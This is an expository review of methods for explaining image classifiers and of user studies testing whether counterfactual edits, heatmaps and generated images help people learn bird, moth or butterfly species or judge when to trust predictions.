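There are too many combinations to check them all, so Goyal and colleagues use a greedy search:

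1. Try each of the $49 \times 49 = 2{,}401$ ways of copying one cell of $I'$ over one cell of $I$, and run $g$ on each result.
2. Keep the copy that gives $c'$ the highest probability.
3. Stop if the network now prefers $c'$ to $c$. Otherwise, search again among the cells not yet used.

The search can miss a smaller solution, for example when two cells have a large effect together but little effect separately. On CUB, it needed 5.3 edits on average when $c'$ was the species with the most similar attributes and 7.4 when $c'$ was a random species.

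The explanation consists of two boxes, one on each photograph. For the goldeneyes, a good explanation would box the round patch in one photograph and the crescent in the other. The boxes show the learner both shapes without naming the difference.

The two boxes do not always mark the same body part. In one published example, the search replaced a bird's head with the long legs of another species. Both boxes fell on the same labelled body part in only 20% of edits, although 97% of the regions were on the bird. Nothing in the network favours replacing a head with another head, as long as the copied features raise the probability of $c'$.

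### Three accuracies and two confidence levels

Goyal and colleagues tested the boxes on 26 machine learning graduate students. Each session covered two species, called Alpha and Bravo. Students sorted nine training photographs with an example of each species shown alongside, and then five test photographs from memory. They got feedback only after a mistake in training, and saw either the counterfactual boxes, a Grad-CAM heatmap or just a message that the answer was wrong. Each student took part in 6.2 sessions on average.

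Mean test accuracy was 78.77% with counterfactual boxes, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 71.09% with neither. One would expect this order if contrast helps learners, but the paper reports that the boxes were better than no explanation at a confidence level of only 87%, and better than Grad-CAM at 51%.

A confidence level of 87% corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.13. If the boxes had no effect, an experiment like this would still produce a difference at least as large about 13 times in 100. Researchers usually require fewer than 5 in 100. For the comparison with Grad-CAM, the figure is about 49 in 100, and the advantage is less than a quarter of a photograph in each five-photograph test.

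The boxes could still be useful despite these numbers. Students saw an explanation only after a mistake, so a student who guessed would see only four or five in nine training photographs. All the groups could also compare the bird with an example of each species, which may have taught them much of what the boxes would have. In a smaller study of nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with the boxes and 61.7% without explanations. Goyal and colleagues write that the comparison with heatmaps needs further study.

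Later work reported the result less carefully. In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) say the same experiments showed that counterfactual feedback is "much more effective" than telling students whether they were right.

### Multiplying three maps

Trying thousands of edits is slow, and Wang and Vasconcelos wanted feedback fast enough for an interactive lesson. Their method, SCOUT, multiplies three heatmaps of the same photograph:

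$$d = a(h_{y^*}) \cdot \bar a(h_{y^c}) \cdot a(s)$$

The map $a(h_{y^*})$ marks the evidence for the predicted class. The map $\bar a(h_{y^c})$ is the complement of the rival class's map, obtained by subtracting that map's value at each position from its highest value. It is therefore zero where the evidence for the rival is strongest. The map $a(s)$ marks the regions that make the classification easy, as measured by a confidence score $s$.

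Suppose a goldeneye's body has the value 0.9 in the maps for both species, and 0.9 is the maximum in the Barrow's map. The complement of the Barrow's map is then zero at the body, so the body disappears from the product. A face patch with 0.8 for the common goldeneye and 0.2 for Barrow's has a product of $0.8 \times (0.9 - 0.2) = 0.56$, before the confidence map scales it. Wang and Vasconcelos added the confidence map because the maps for two similar species often cover most of the bird, and combining only those two gives a result too blurred to isolate a small detail.

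SCOUT produces the second half of the explanation by repeating the calculation on a photograph of the rival class, with the classes reversed. On a VGG-16 network, it processed about 26 images per second, while the method of Goyal and colleagues took 50 seconds per image.

The confidence score can come from the classifier's own probabilities or from a separate network that learns to predict how hard an image is. Wang and Vasconcelos checked whether the highlighted regions contained body parts that differ between the species, and the separate network's score gave the best results. A map that uses this score partly describes a network that does not choose the label.

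Their teaching experiment used two bird species, the Kentucky warbler and the hooded warbler (*Setophaga citrina*). In a preliminary test of 20 photographs, all the students chose "Don't know" every time. They then studied ten pairs of photographs and took a test of 20 questions. Students who saw only the regions SCOUT highlighted, with the rest of each photograph darkened, averaged 95%. Those shown random regions in the same way averaged 60%, and those shown the whole photographs averaged 77%.

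The random regions are a valuable control that the earlier experiments lacked, because they rule out the possibility that any highlighting helps by making people look harder. The comparison with whole photographs is more striking, since the students did better when they saw less of the bird. However, the paper does not report the number of students or how much their scores varied. The two species may also have been unusually suitable, and no group was taught with the boxes of Goyal and colleagues or with ordinary heatmaps.

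### Comparing matching body parts

SCOUT scored much lower in a larger experiment. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) compared three methods on 155 pairs of easily confused CUB species with 25 online workers. They labelled the species A and B because a name such as "Red-headed Woodpecker" gives the answer away. For each pair of species, the workers studied ten pairs of photographs, blurred outside the chosen regions, and then classified ten test images.

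| Source of the highlighted regions | Random photographs | Photographs chosen for better part matching |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |

The score of 77.4% is a better estimate of how well people can learn from SCOUT's maps than the 95% on one pair of warblers. On random photographs, the new method scored about three percentage points higher than SCOUT, a modest gain, and the paper reports no significance test for it. No group saw whole photographs or random regions, so the experiment can compare the three methods but can't show that people learned more from any of them than they would have from plain examples.

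What distinguishes the new method is that it tries to compare a head with a head and a wing with a wing. It keeps the edits of Goyal and colleagues but uses a second network, $u$, to judge whether two cells show the same body part. The estimated likelihood that cell $i$ of the query matches cell $j$ of the comparison photograph is

$$\mathcal{L}_s(i,j) = \frac{\exp\bigl(u(I)_i \cdot u(I')_j/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{j'}\exp\bigl(u(I)_i \cdot u(I')_{j'}/\tau\bigr)}$$

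where $\tau$ controls how strongly the best match stands out. Each step then selects the edit with the highest value of

$$\log g_{c'} + \lambda \log \mathcal{L}_s$$

where $g_{c'}$ is the classifier's probability for $c'$ after the edit. The researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.4.

Suppose that copying a Barrow's goldeneye's tail over the query's face would raise the probability of "Barrow's" to 0.30, while copying its face there would raise it to only 0.20. With $\lambda = 0$, the tail scores higher. If the match likelihoods are 0.01 for the tail and 0.5 for the face, the combined values are about −3.0 and −1.9, so the face scores higher.

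The second network learned from unlabelled pictures. The bird classifier's own features were a poor substitute. A classifier has to separate one species' beak from another's, so its features for the two may be far apart and give little help in recognising that both are beaks. When Vandenhende and colleagues used those features to judge similarity, the edits matched body parts in 10.1% of cases, compared with 22.0% for the network trained without labels. A network trained on labelled body parts did hardly any better than the one trained without labels, at 22.2%.

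### The price of a clearer comparison

The researchers also measured the effect of each part of their method on CUB. Besides using the matching term, they let the search copy cells from several photographs of the rival species.

| Version of the search | Regions near a labelled body part | Same part in both photographs | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 |
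| With the matching term | 52.1% | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| With several comparison photographs | 65.6% | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| With both | 69.2% | 36.0% | 3.8 |

The matching term alone more than doubled the share of edits that compared the same part, but it increased the number of edits from 5.5 to 6.8. More edits are needed because the search passes over the copy that would change the classifier's output most and takes one that a person can understand. Requiring cells to match strictly, instead of favouring matches, increased the number of edits to 9.3 and gave worse matching, at 13.3%.

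Using several comparison photographs offsets most of this, because the search is more likely to find a bird in a similar pose with the relevant part in view. The full method needs fewer edits than the original, but the term still raises the number from 3.5 to 3.8 when several photographs are used. The teaching experiment used only one comparison photograph for each query, to keep the three methods comparable.

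Vandenhende and colleagues consider their explanations faithful because the second network influences only which edits the search selects. The original classifier still computes every probability, and the search continues until that classifier's prediction changes. However large $\lambda$ is, a finished series of edits therefore shows that replacing those cells makes the classifier predict the other species.

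The highlighted part is not necessarily the one the classifier relies on most. As $\lambda$ grows, the search can begin with edits that match well but hardly affect the output. The learners in the experiment saw only the first edit, which is usually not enough to change the label, so what they saw had a weaker connection to the classifier than the complete series of edits has.

Large receptive fields also make the location of a cell's information less precise, as Vandenhende and colleagues note. A cell's receptive field is the area of the photograph that can influence its features. In VGG-16, it is 212 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, so copying the cell over the face may also copy information about the breast or the water.

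An auditor has a different reason to be careful, because background regions that distract a learner could be the first sign of a shortcut. The original search placed 94.2% of its regions on the bird, and the full new method placed 99.1% there. Both explained the same kind of classifier on the same dataset, so the difference comes from the method of explanation. The matching term could in principle still select a shortcut, because ripples on one lake match ripples on another. But a developer looking for faults would do better to start with $\lambda = 0$ and accept some comparisons of heads with legs.

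The mismatches do matter for learners. The second column of the teaching results covers photographs that the researchers chose because their own method matched parts better on them than the other methods did. Learners' accuracy fell by more than 12 points with the two older methods and rose slightly with the new one. This selection favours the new method, so the gap of almost 18 points is not an estimate of its usual advantage. It does suggest that learners can do much worse when they are shown a wing compared with a head than when they are shown two wings.

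Vandenhende and colleagues also tried to describe the difference in words, which the boxes don't do. They identified the body part in the edited cell and expressed the classifier's weights as a combination of weights for named attributes, such as a striped wing. The attribute whose contribution changed most became the label. It was a real difference between the two species in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% for Goyal and colleagues' regions and 46.7% for SCOUT's. These labels could help learners, since students in the experiment with arrows learned faster from marks with labels. But the researchers didn't test them on learners, who would also learn mistakes from the quarter of labels that are wrong.

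### Leaving out what beginners already see

Omitting evidence can also make an explanation more useful. Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me*, reasoned that a beginner gains little from a highlight on something obvious. To estimate what beginners notice, they took online workers' descriptions of CUB photographs and linked them to regions of each photograph. Their method starts from $\max(S_{\text{expert}} - S_{\text{novice}}, 0)$, where $S_{\text{expert}}$ is the classifier's attention to each region and $S_{\text{novice}}$ is the beginners'. A training step then selects the remaining regions that best make up the difference between the beginners' and the classifier's ability to name the species.

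Participants had to find which of five photographs showed the same species as a query photograph. Fifty people got 2,407 trials wrong in total, and at least a day later the researchers gave each person their own failed trials again, with highlights on the query. On average, people corrected 53.39% of their mistakes when the highlights showed the regions that beginners overlook, 47.05% when they showed the classifier's full attention and 40.02% when they showed the regions that beginners notice anyway.

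The last figure is a useful baseline because those highlights should have added little. It suggests that people would have corrected many of their mistakes on a second attempt with no help. The full attention map is a more complete account of the classifier, but the edited version helped people more. With seven highlighted regions, people found the picture cluttered and did noticeably worse. The highlights stayed visible while people answered, so the experiment measured how much they helped with the task. Nobody tested whether the participants could recognise the birds afterwards without them.

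### Exaggerating the difference in the picture

All these methods mark places in a photograph and leave its contents alone. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, instead used a classifier to alter the teaching pictures so that the distinguishing features became easier to see. They started with a network trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes, because the changes that raise such a network's scores tend to make sense to people. They then searched for the change $\delta$ to picture $x$ that maximises

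$$L_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) - \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c\neq \text{true}} L_c(x+\delta)$$

where $L_c$ is the score of class $c$ before softmax and $|C|$ is the number of classes. A limit on the size of $\delta$ keeps the change subtle. In pictures of one moth species, the spot on each wing became larger.

Learners began with easy, strongly altered pictures and moved on to harder, unaltered ones. The classifier's score for the true class measured difficulty, since people make fewer mistakes on pictures with high scores. After 128 training pictures, everyone was tested on unaltered pictures chosen at random. On four species of moth, average accuracy was 60% with the full method and 47% for people trained on ordinary random pictures. On four kinds of skin lesion, the averages were 47% and 38%, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant, so these results are stronger evidence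 than any of the bird experiments that people can learn from a classifier.

However, much of the benefit did not depend on altering the pictures. People who saw only unaltered pictures, in no particular order but with easy ones more common, scored 58% on the moths and 45% on the lesions. People who saw altered pictures that were not selected for difficulty scored the same. The classifier was thus about as useful for choosing clear examples as for exaggerating their features, and choosing examples has the advantage of showing learners only real moths and moles. Strong alterations made harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs, which emphasises their difference from melanoma but hides how varied they are.

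## Images generated to show how one class differs from another

Talbot and colleagues made the spots on their moths larger with the help of a network trained to withstand small, harmful changes. On an ordinary network, a similar search usually produces a change that nobody can see. A search for a counterfactual image $x'$ typically starts from a photograph $x$ and minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y') + D(x', x)$$

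where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the classifier's output $f(x')$ is from the desired class $y'$, $D$ measures the distance between the two pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An adversarial example, which is a picture altered slightly to make a classifier fail, can solve the same problem. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes the two searches as very similar.

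Invisible changes can flip a label because a photograph contains so many numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each of which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a network scores the common goldeneye 2 points above Barrow's goldeneye, and the gradient of this difference has an average size of 0.002 per value. An attacker can shift every value by 0.01 in whichever direction favours Barrow's. If the effects add up, the difference changes by $150{,}528 \times 0.002 \times 0.01 \approx 3$ points and the label becomes "Barrow's goldeneye", although the picture looks the same.

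This change is a faithful explanation because it flips the network's label. But a reader learns nothing about ducks from it, since the patch on the face is still round. One remedy is to use a robust network, like the one Talbot and colleagues used, but the explanation then describes a different and often less accurate classifier, as with Bhusal and colleagues' cleaner heatmaps.

### Letting a generator draw the change

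The other remedy is to let a generative model draw the new picture. Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from photographs. In training, the computer mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so the photograph gradually disappears. A network learns to predict the noise, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture by removing a little at a time. To edit an existing photograph, one can add only some of the noise, so that the general layout survives, and steer the removal towards another class. The rule for steering comes from Bayes' theorem:

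$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

The diffusion model supplies $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which points towards images like those it was trained on, and a classifier supplies $\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$, which points towards the desired class. The diffusion model tends to remove faint noise patterns because they are unlikely in real photographs, so changing the classifier's output has to involve a more visible change to the image.

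However, the diffusion model's term contains no information about the classifier. Barrow's goldeneye has a crescent-shaped patch, a steeper forehead and darker sides than the common goldeneye, and a generator trained on photographs of both may have learned that these features go together. If a classifier uses only the patch, the generator may still change all three. A learner would benefit because all three differences are real, but an auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier used the forehead.

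In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) describe how an earlier method edited a photograph of a jay until a classifier labelled it a bulbul, another kind of songbird. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had led to the new label.

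### Moving a picture by the difference between class averages

Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, designed their edits for learners. Their generator takes its instructions from a CLIP embedding, the list of numbers with which CLIP represents a picture, so nobody has to describe the classes in words. For a photograph $x_0$ with embedding $c$, the method has three steps:

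1. **Inversion.** Add separately drawn noise to the photograph at each of $T$ levels, which gives $x_1, \dots, x_T$. Then calculate the random part that would take the generator exactly from each noisy picture to the next cleaner one:

$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c)}{\sigma_t}$$

   Here $\mu_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of the cleaner picture and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of randomness at that step. With these values and the original embedding, the generator reproduces the photograph.
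2. **Shift.** Average the embeddings of the training pictures in each class, and add the difference between the averages to the photograph's own embedding:

$$\hat c = c + \omega\,(\bar c_{\text{target}} - \bar c_{\text{source}})$$

   The number $\omega$ sets the strength of the shift.
3. **Sampling.** Run the generator again with the stored values $z_t$ and the new embedding:

$$\hat x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(\hat x_t, \hat c) + \sigma_t z_t$$

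   Skipping more of the early, noisy steps keeps the result closer to the original.

The stored values preserve the individual animal, while the shift changes what differs between the classes. A butterfly's pose varies from picture to picture but may be about the same on average for both species. Subtracting one average from the other would then remove the pose but keep a line that crosses the wings of only one species.

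Images generated to show how two classes differ can also include differences in their backgrounds. When Chiquier and colleagues edited photographs of squirreltail, a grass from dry places, to look like Canada wild rye, which grows in wetter ones, the background changed more than the plant. They consider this both a limitation and a useful way to reveal bias in a dataset. A student could wrongly learn from such an edit to tell the grasses apart by their backgrounds, even though no classifier had learned a shortcut.

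A group of three classifiers helps to select these edits, but no classifier guides them. The researchers generated ten versions of each edit and, among those that changed the group's label, kept the one closest to the original. The features that change come from the class averages and the generator, so the result explains the categories as they appear in the training pictures but can't show what any of the three classifiers relied on.

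The method needs few examples. For most of the datasets, averaging more than about 50 images per class did not bring the edits closer to the original pictures. Adapting the generator to the subject mattered more for butterflies, where it raised the share of successful edits from 31% to 100%.

### Monarchs, viceroys and black holes

Chiquier and colleagues tested the edits on two pairs of classes. The first was monarch and viceroy butterflies, which are both orange and black and hard to tell apart. The second was simulated images of gas around a black hole, made under two assumptions about the gas and its magnetic field, which astronomers call MAD and SANE.

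The participants were students who knew neither subject and volunteered in exchange for baked goods. For each subject, three groups of ten people studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images, half from each class. One group spent the whole time on ordinary labelled images. Another spent one minute on those and two minutes on videos, made with the best competing method, that showed real images changing into the other class. The third group did the same with DIFFusion's videos. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation in brackets.

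| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.6 (13.7) | 61.6 (22.8) |
| Labelled images and the competing method's videos | 77.2 (11.5) | 62.8 (16.8) |
| Labelled images and DIFFusion's videos | 90.8 (4.8) | 87.8 (10.4) |

Compared with labelled images alone, DIFFusion's videos raised scores by 12 points on black holes ($p = 0.016$) and 26 points on butterflies ($p = 0.004$). These effects are large for three minutes of study, and they were significant even with ten people per group. Scores also varied less, and nine of the ten people who studied DIFFusion's butterfly videos scored above 80%.

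The competing method's videos also showed one class turning into the other, so movement alone cannot explain the improvement. All its butterfly edits changed the classifiers' label in the researchers' tests, but people learned no more from them than from ordinary pictures. An edit can therefore change a classifier's label without showing a person what to look for. In the published examples, the competing method did not draw the line across the viceroy's wings, but DIFFusion did.

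For these butterflies, a labelled arrow to that line might work just as well, but no group in the study saw one. The case for generated images is stronger with the black holes, because the researchers did not know the distinguishing features beforehand and found them by looking at the edits. MAD images tend to have a more prominent photon ring, a bright circle of light around the black hole, while SANE images have more uniform wisps of gas. The study did not test how much people remembered later.

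### Tying the edit to one classifier

The labels a method of this kind uses can determine whether it explains the categories or a classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2024), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced TIME, which needs only a classifier's predictions, not access to its inner workings. TIME learns a code for each class from the pictures the classifier has assigned to it, and the generator uses that code to draw the class. When Chiquier and colleagues compared TIME with their own method, they gave TIME the true labels instead, so it explained the categories.

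If the classifier is right 98% of the time, its labels are nearly identical to the true labels. TIME's edits would then look much the same whether the classifier used the goldeneye's face patch or the ripples on the water. Telling these cases apart requires more information from the classifier, such as its gradients or its responses to separate edits.

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) guided a diffusion model with the classifier they wanted to explain. They also needed a separate robust network to keep the search away from meaningless changes, so the final image depends on two models besides the one being explained.

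Sobieski and colleagues limit the generator's influence by deciding in advance which part of the picture may change. If the mask $R$ is 1 inside this region and 0 elsewhere, the new picture $x$ must satisfy

$$(1-R)\odot x = (1-R)\odot x^*$$

where $x^*$ is the original and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The generator starts with noise inside the region and fills it in, while the classifier's gradient steers it towards the new label. At each step, the classifier receives an estimate of the finished picture, because its gradients on noisy images are unreliable. The region can come from a heatmap, a program that outlines objects, or a user with a digital brush.

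Using hand-drawn regions, the researchers changed the label from "cat" to "tiger" by editing either the paws or the snout. They also turned an arctic fox into a red fox by editing either the ears and muzzle or the paws and stomach. An unrestricted edit would probably have changed everything at once, so it would not have shown that either area was enough. Since everything outside the region stays the same, the new label must result from the change inside it, but the edit does not separate the effects of colour and shape within the region.

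A successful edit doesn't show that the region mattered for the original label either. Sobieski and colleagues also paired photographs with random regions covering 10–20% of the picture. Edits within these regions changed the label for 87.6% of photographs of zebras and sorrel horses, about 97% of those of cheetahs and cougars, and about 97% of those of two cat breeds. The researchers present this as evidence of their method's versatility. But if a random region is nearly always enough, a successful edit of the beak is weak evidence that the classifier normally relies on the beak. How much the region had to change would be more informative.

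### Realistic pictures that are still adversarial

A realistic picture may also flip the label for an accidental reason. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training a new network, with different random starting weights, to imitate the classifier. If an edit flips the original's label but not the copy's, it probably exploits a quirk of the original's weights.

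In one experiment, Bender and colleagues added a mark like a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that the mark correlated with smiling. DiME, an earlier diffusion method, flipped the classifier's label for 88.5% of the photographs, but only 12.4% of those edits also flipped the label given by a copy of the classifier. Their method, SCE, flipped the classifier's label for 94%, and all of those edits also flipped the copy's label. SCE follows the gradients of a smoother imitation of the classifier, but stops only when the original classifier's output changes.

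An edit that fails on the copy still shows how the original network behaves, and someone who wants to know how easily that network fails may need to see it. The test is more useful for finding the general pattern a classifier has learned. Bender and colleagues argue that whether a picture reveals this pattern matters more than how good it looks.

SCE also looks for several answers by preventing each new edit from repeating the last. For a classifier of blond hair, one edit darkened the hair and another made the face look more masculine, which revealed that the classifier was using sex as a shortcut. To measure whether such edits help repair a classifier, the researchers had a simulated user with access to the correct answers use them to improve the training data. On the photographs with tags, retraining with SCE's edits removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors, compared with 3% for DiME's.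 Because no people took part, these figures do not show whether a developer would have understood the pictures.

### Changing a named concept

Instead of choosing a region, a user can choose a concept. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, built a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", into the diffusion model itself. Changing "smiling" from 0 to 1 tells the generator what to draw. At each step, the noise to remove is

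$$M \odot \epsilon_{\text{concept}} + (1-M)\odot \epsilon_{\text{original}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{original}}$ is the noise that separates the current picture from the original. The mask $M$ is 1 where a classifier's gradient suggests that the concept depends on the picture. There, removing $\epsilon_{\text{concept}}$ draws the new concept. Everywhere else, $M$ is 0 and removing $\epsilon_{\text{original}}$ restores the original.

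On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the method produced a smile that a separate classifier recognised in 97.9% of cases. L-DVCE, a variant of Augustin and colleagues' method, succeeded in 99.8% of cases but changed the pictures more and sometimes produced glowing teeth.

The two methods differed much more when the researchers tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE changed the classifier's answer in 74.8% of cases, often with unconvincing facial hair. The concept-based method did so in 1.3%, because its generator had learned that women do not have beards and left the faces almost unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as consistency with the data. It is a serious drawback for an auditor who wants to know how the classifier would respond to a woman with a beard, because the generator did not produce one. Someone who saw only the unchanged picture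 might conclude that beards do not affect the classifier, when the face stayed the same because the dataset has few bearded women.

### When people and classifiers change their answers

The edits that matter to a classifier may differ from those that matter to a person. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using photographs taken from cars, which a classifier had to label "stop" or "move". The method compares the objects in a "stop" picture with those in a similar "move" picture and finds the smallest overall change, made up of additions, removals and replacements, that turns one list of objects into the other. The size of a replacement depends on how far apart the two words are in WordNet, a database of word meanings. A diffusion model with no access to the classifier then makes these edits one at a time until the label changes.

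Thirty-one people looked at these sequences, marked the step at which they thought "stop" should become "move", and said whether the pictures looked free of serious faults. The models included three convolutional networks (DenseNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet), an image transformer (Swin), and several versions of Claude, a general model that accepts text and images.

| Model | Edits before the model's label changed | Edits before people's label changed | Difference | Pictures people judged visually correct |
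|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 3.01 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 5.08 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 3.30 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 4.06 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 1.03 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 0.86 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 1.13 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 4.33 | 2.69 | 1.64 | 70.0% |

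In one example, a car blocks the road. After the diffusion model removed the car, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both chose "move". DenseNet changed its label only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models classified these scenes by features that people also use, while the other networks relied on something harder to put into words.

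The direction of the difference is partly a result of the design, because each sequence ended when the model changed its label. People could not choose a later step, although they could answer that no step was enough. The size of the difference is more informative. It was three to five edits for the specialised networks but less than two for every version of Claude. But this comparison favours Claude, because its prompt asked whether the car had to stop or move given its surroundings, which is close to what the participants were judging. The specialised networks had only learned from labelled examples. Spanos and colleagues describe their group of participants as modest and their results as early insights.

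Damage to the pictures makes the long sequences hard to interpret. People judged only about 60% of DenseNet's pictures visually correct, so accumulated faults, rather than the last object edited, may have changed its label. The early steps are easier to interpret. Removing the car is a good explanation of why a driver could now move, but it would be a false explanation of DenseNet's output, which was still "stop" when the road was clear.

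## Judging whether a prediction is right

The people who judged the edited road scenes could see whether a car was in the way, but users of a classifier often can't check its answer so easily. Someone who photographs a duck and gets the label "Barrow's goldeneye" from an app has to decide whether to believe it. An explanation helps if it makes that person more likely to accept right labels than wrong ones.

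Suppose that a classifier is right with probability $\pi$, and that a user accepts a share $a$ of its right labels and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The user's decisions are then correct with probability

$$\pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b)$$

An explanation that raises both $a$ and $b$ by 0.1 makes the user more trusting but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The user's accuracy rises by 6 percentage points if the classifier is right 80% of the time, but falls by about 3 points if the classifier is right only a third of the time. Experimenters often include many more mistakes than a working classifier would make, so looking at $a$ and $b$ separately is useful.

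### Believing right and wrong labels

*HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations; Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured both shares for four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that scores small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with patches of training pictures. In each of 19 studies, 50 online workers judged one method on one task.

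In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. The results for CUB were:

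| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked when the network was right | Correct class picked when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. With Grad-CAM, their belief was almost useless as a guide to whether a prediction was right. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and its users believe predictions at the same rates as the participants, about 81% of the predictions they believe will be right with Grad-CAM and about 85% with ProtoPNet.

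Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already assumes. Once people have a prediction and some reasons for it, they tend to believe it. However, the study had no group without explanations, because a prediction with no name and no explanation would have given people nothing to judge. The explanations failed to prevent misplaced belief, but they may not have caused it, since unsure participants may prefer to say yes.

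The distinction task reduces this bias by making people compare several explanations. When the network was right, participants chose the correct class more often than the 25% expected from guessing. When it was wrong, people with Grad-CAM maps identified the bird's correct class no more often than chance. But when asked which class the network had chosen, people with the same kind of map answered correctly 53.6% of the time on wrong predictions.

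BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so participants could identify its prediction by finding the reddest of four maps. They did so in only 50.4% of cases when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, evidently because the maps for competing species looked much alike.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would choose a network without explanations over one with them only if it were 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk task such as driving. They rated their understanding of the methods between "fair" and "good", but lowered these ratings after seeing their scores.

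### Guessing which mistake the network made

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph and gave them the correct label. The workers then had to pick which of five labels the classifier had wrongly chosen. Some also saw five heatmaps of the photograph from Grad-CAM and two other methods.

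In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.81 without heatmaps and 0.73 with them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment was stricter, with the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers, and accuracy again fell, from 0.73 to 0.63. The researchers had sorted the photographs by the probable cause of the mistake:

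| Probable cause | Photographs | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| The network looked at only part of the object | 44 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| The network labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| The network relied on the background or scene | 18 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| The dataset's own label may be wrong | 6 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

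The drops for look-alike classes and for backgrounds were statistically significant, while the two small gains were not. Look-alikes account for most of the overall drop, and they were easy to guess without help. The four other options were drawn at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a worker who knew that the network had mislabelled one duck could pick the other duck from a list that also contained a violin and a bus. The heatmaps may have distracted people from this strategy.

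Shen and Huang suggest that the maps may be inaccurate, particularly when the classifier fails, or that people may miss differences between maps that matter to the network. Showing five maps at once could also have confused people. In an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people saw one kind of heatmap on similar photographs before each prediction, and their accuracy rose slightly.

A written rule may not help people predict a model much better. *AtomEx* (2026) turns a classifier's behaviour into a scorecard that awards whole-number points for recognisable features. After studying a card and six solved examples, participants correctly predicted the model's yes-or-no answer for 60.4% of new photographs, which was above chance, but they still made many mistakes.

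### Heatmaps at random

If people use heatmaps to decide how far to trust a prediction, a bad heatmap should make them more cautious. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this with 1,058 online participants, who guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most first saw a network's guess. Some also saw a heatmap from that network, which usually marked the eyes and the lines on the face. Others saw a heatmap from a different network, which had learned to use the background's brightness as a shortcut, or a random heatmap centred near the edge of the picture. The network's guesses were the same in every case.

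| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| The photograph only | 10.0 |
| The network's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and the network's own heatmap | 8.0 |
| The guess and the other network's heatmap | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 |
| The guess, presented as coming from an AI named Pat | 8.0 |

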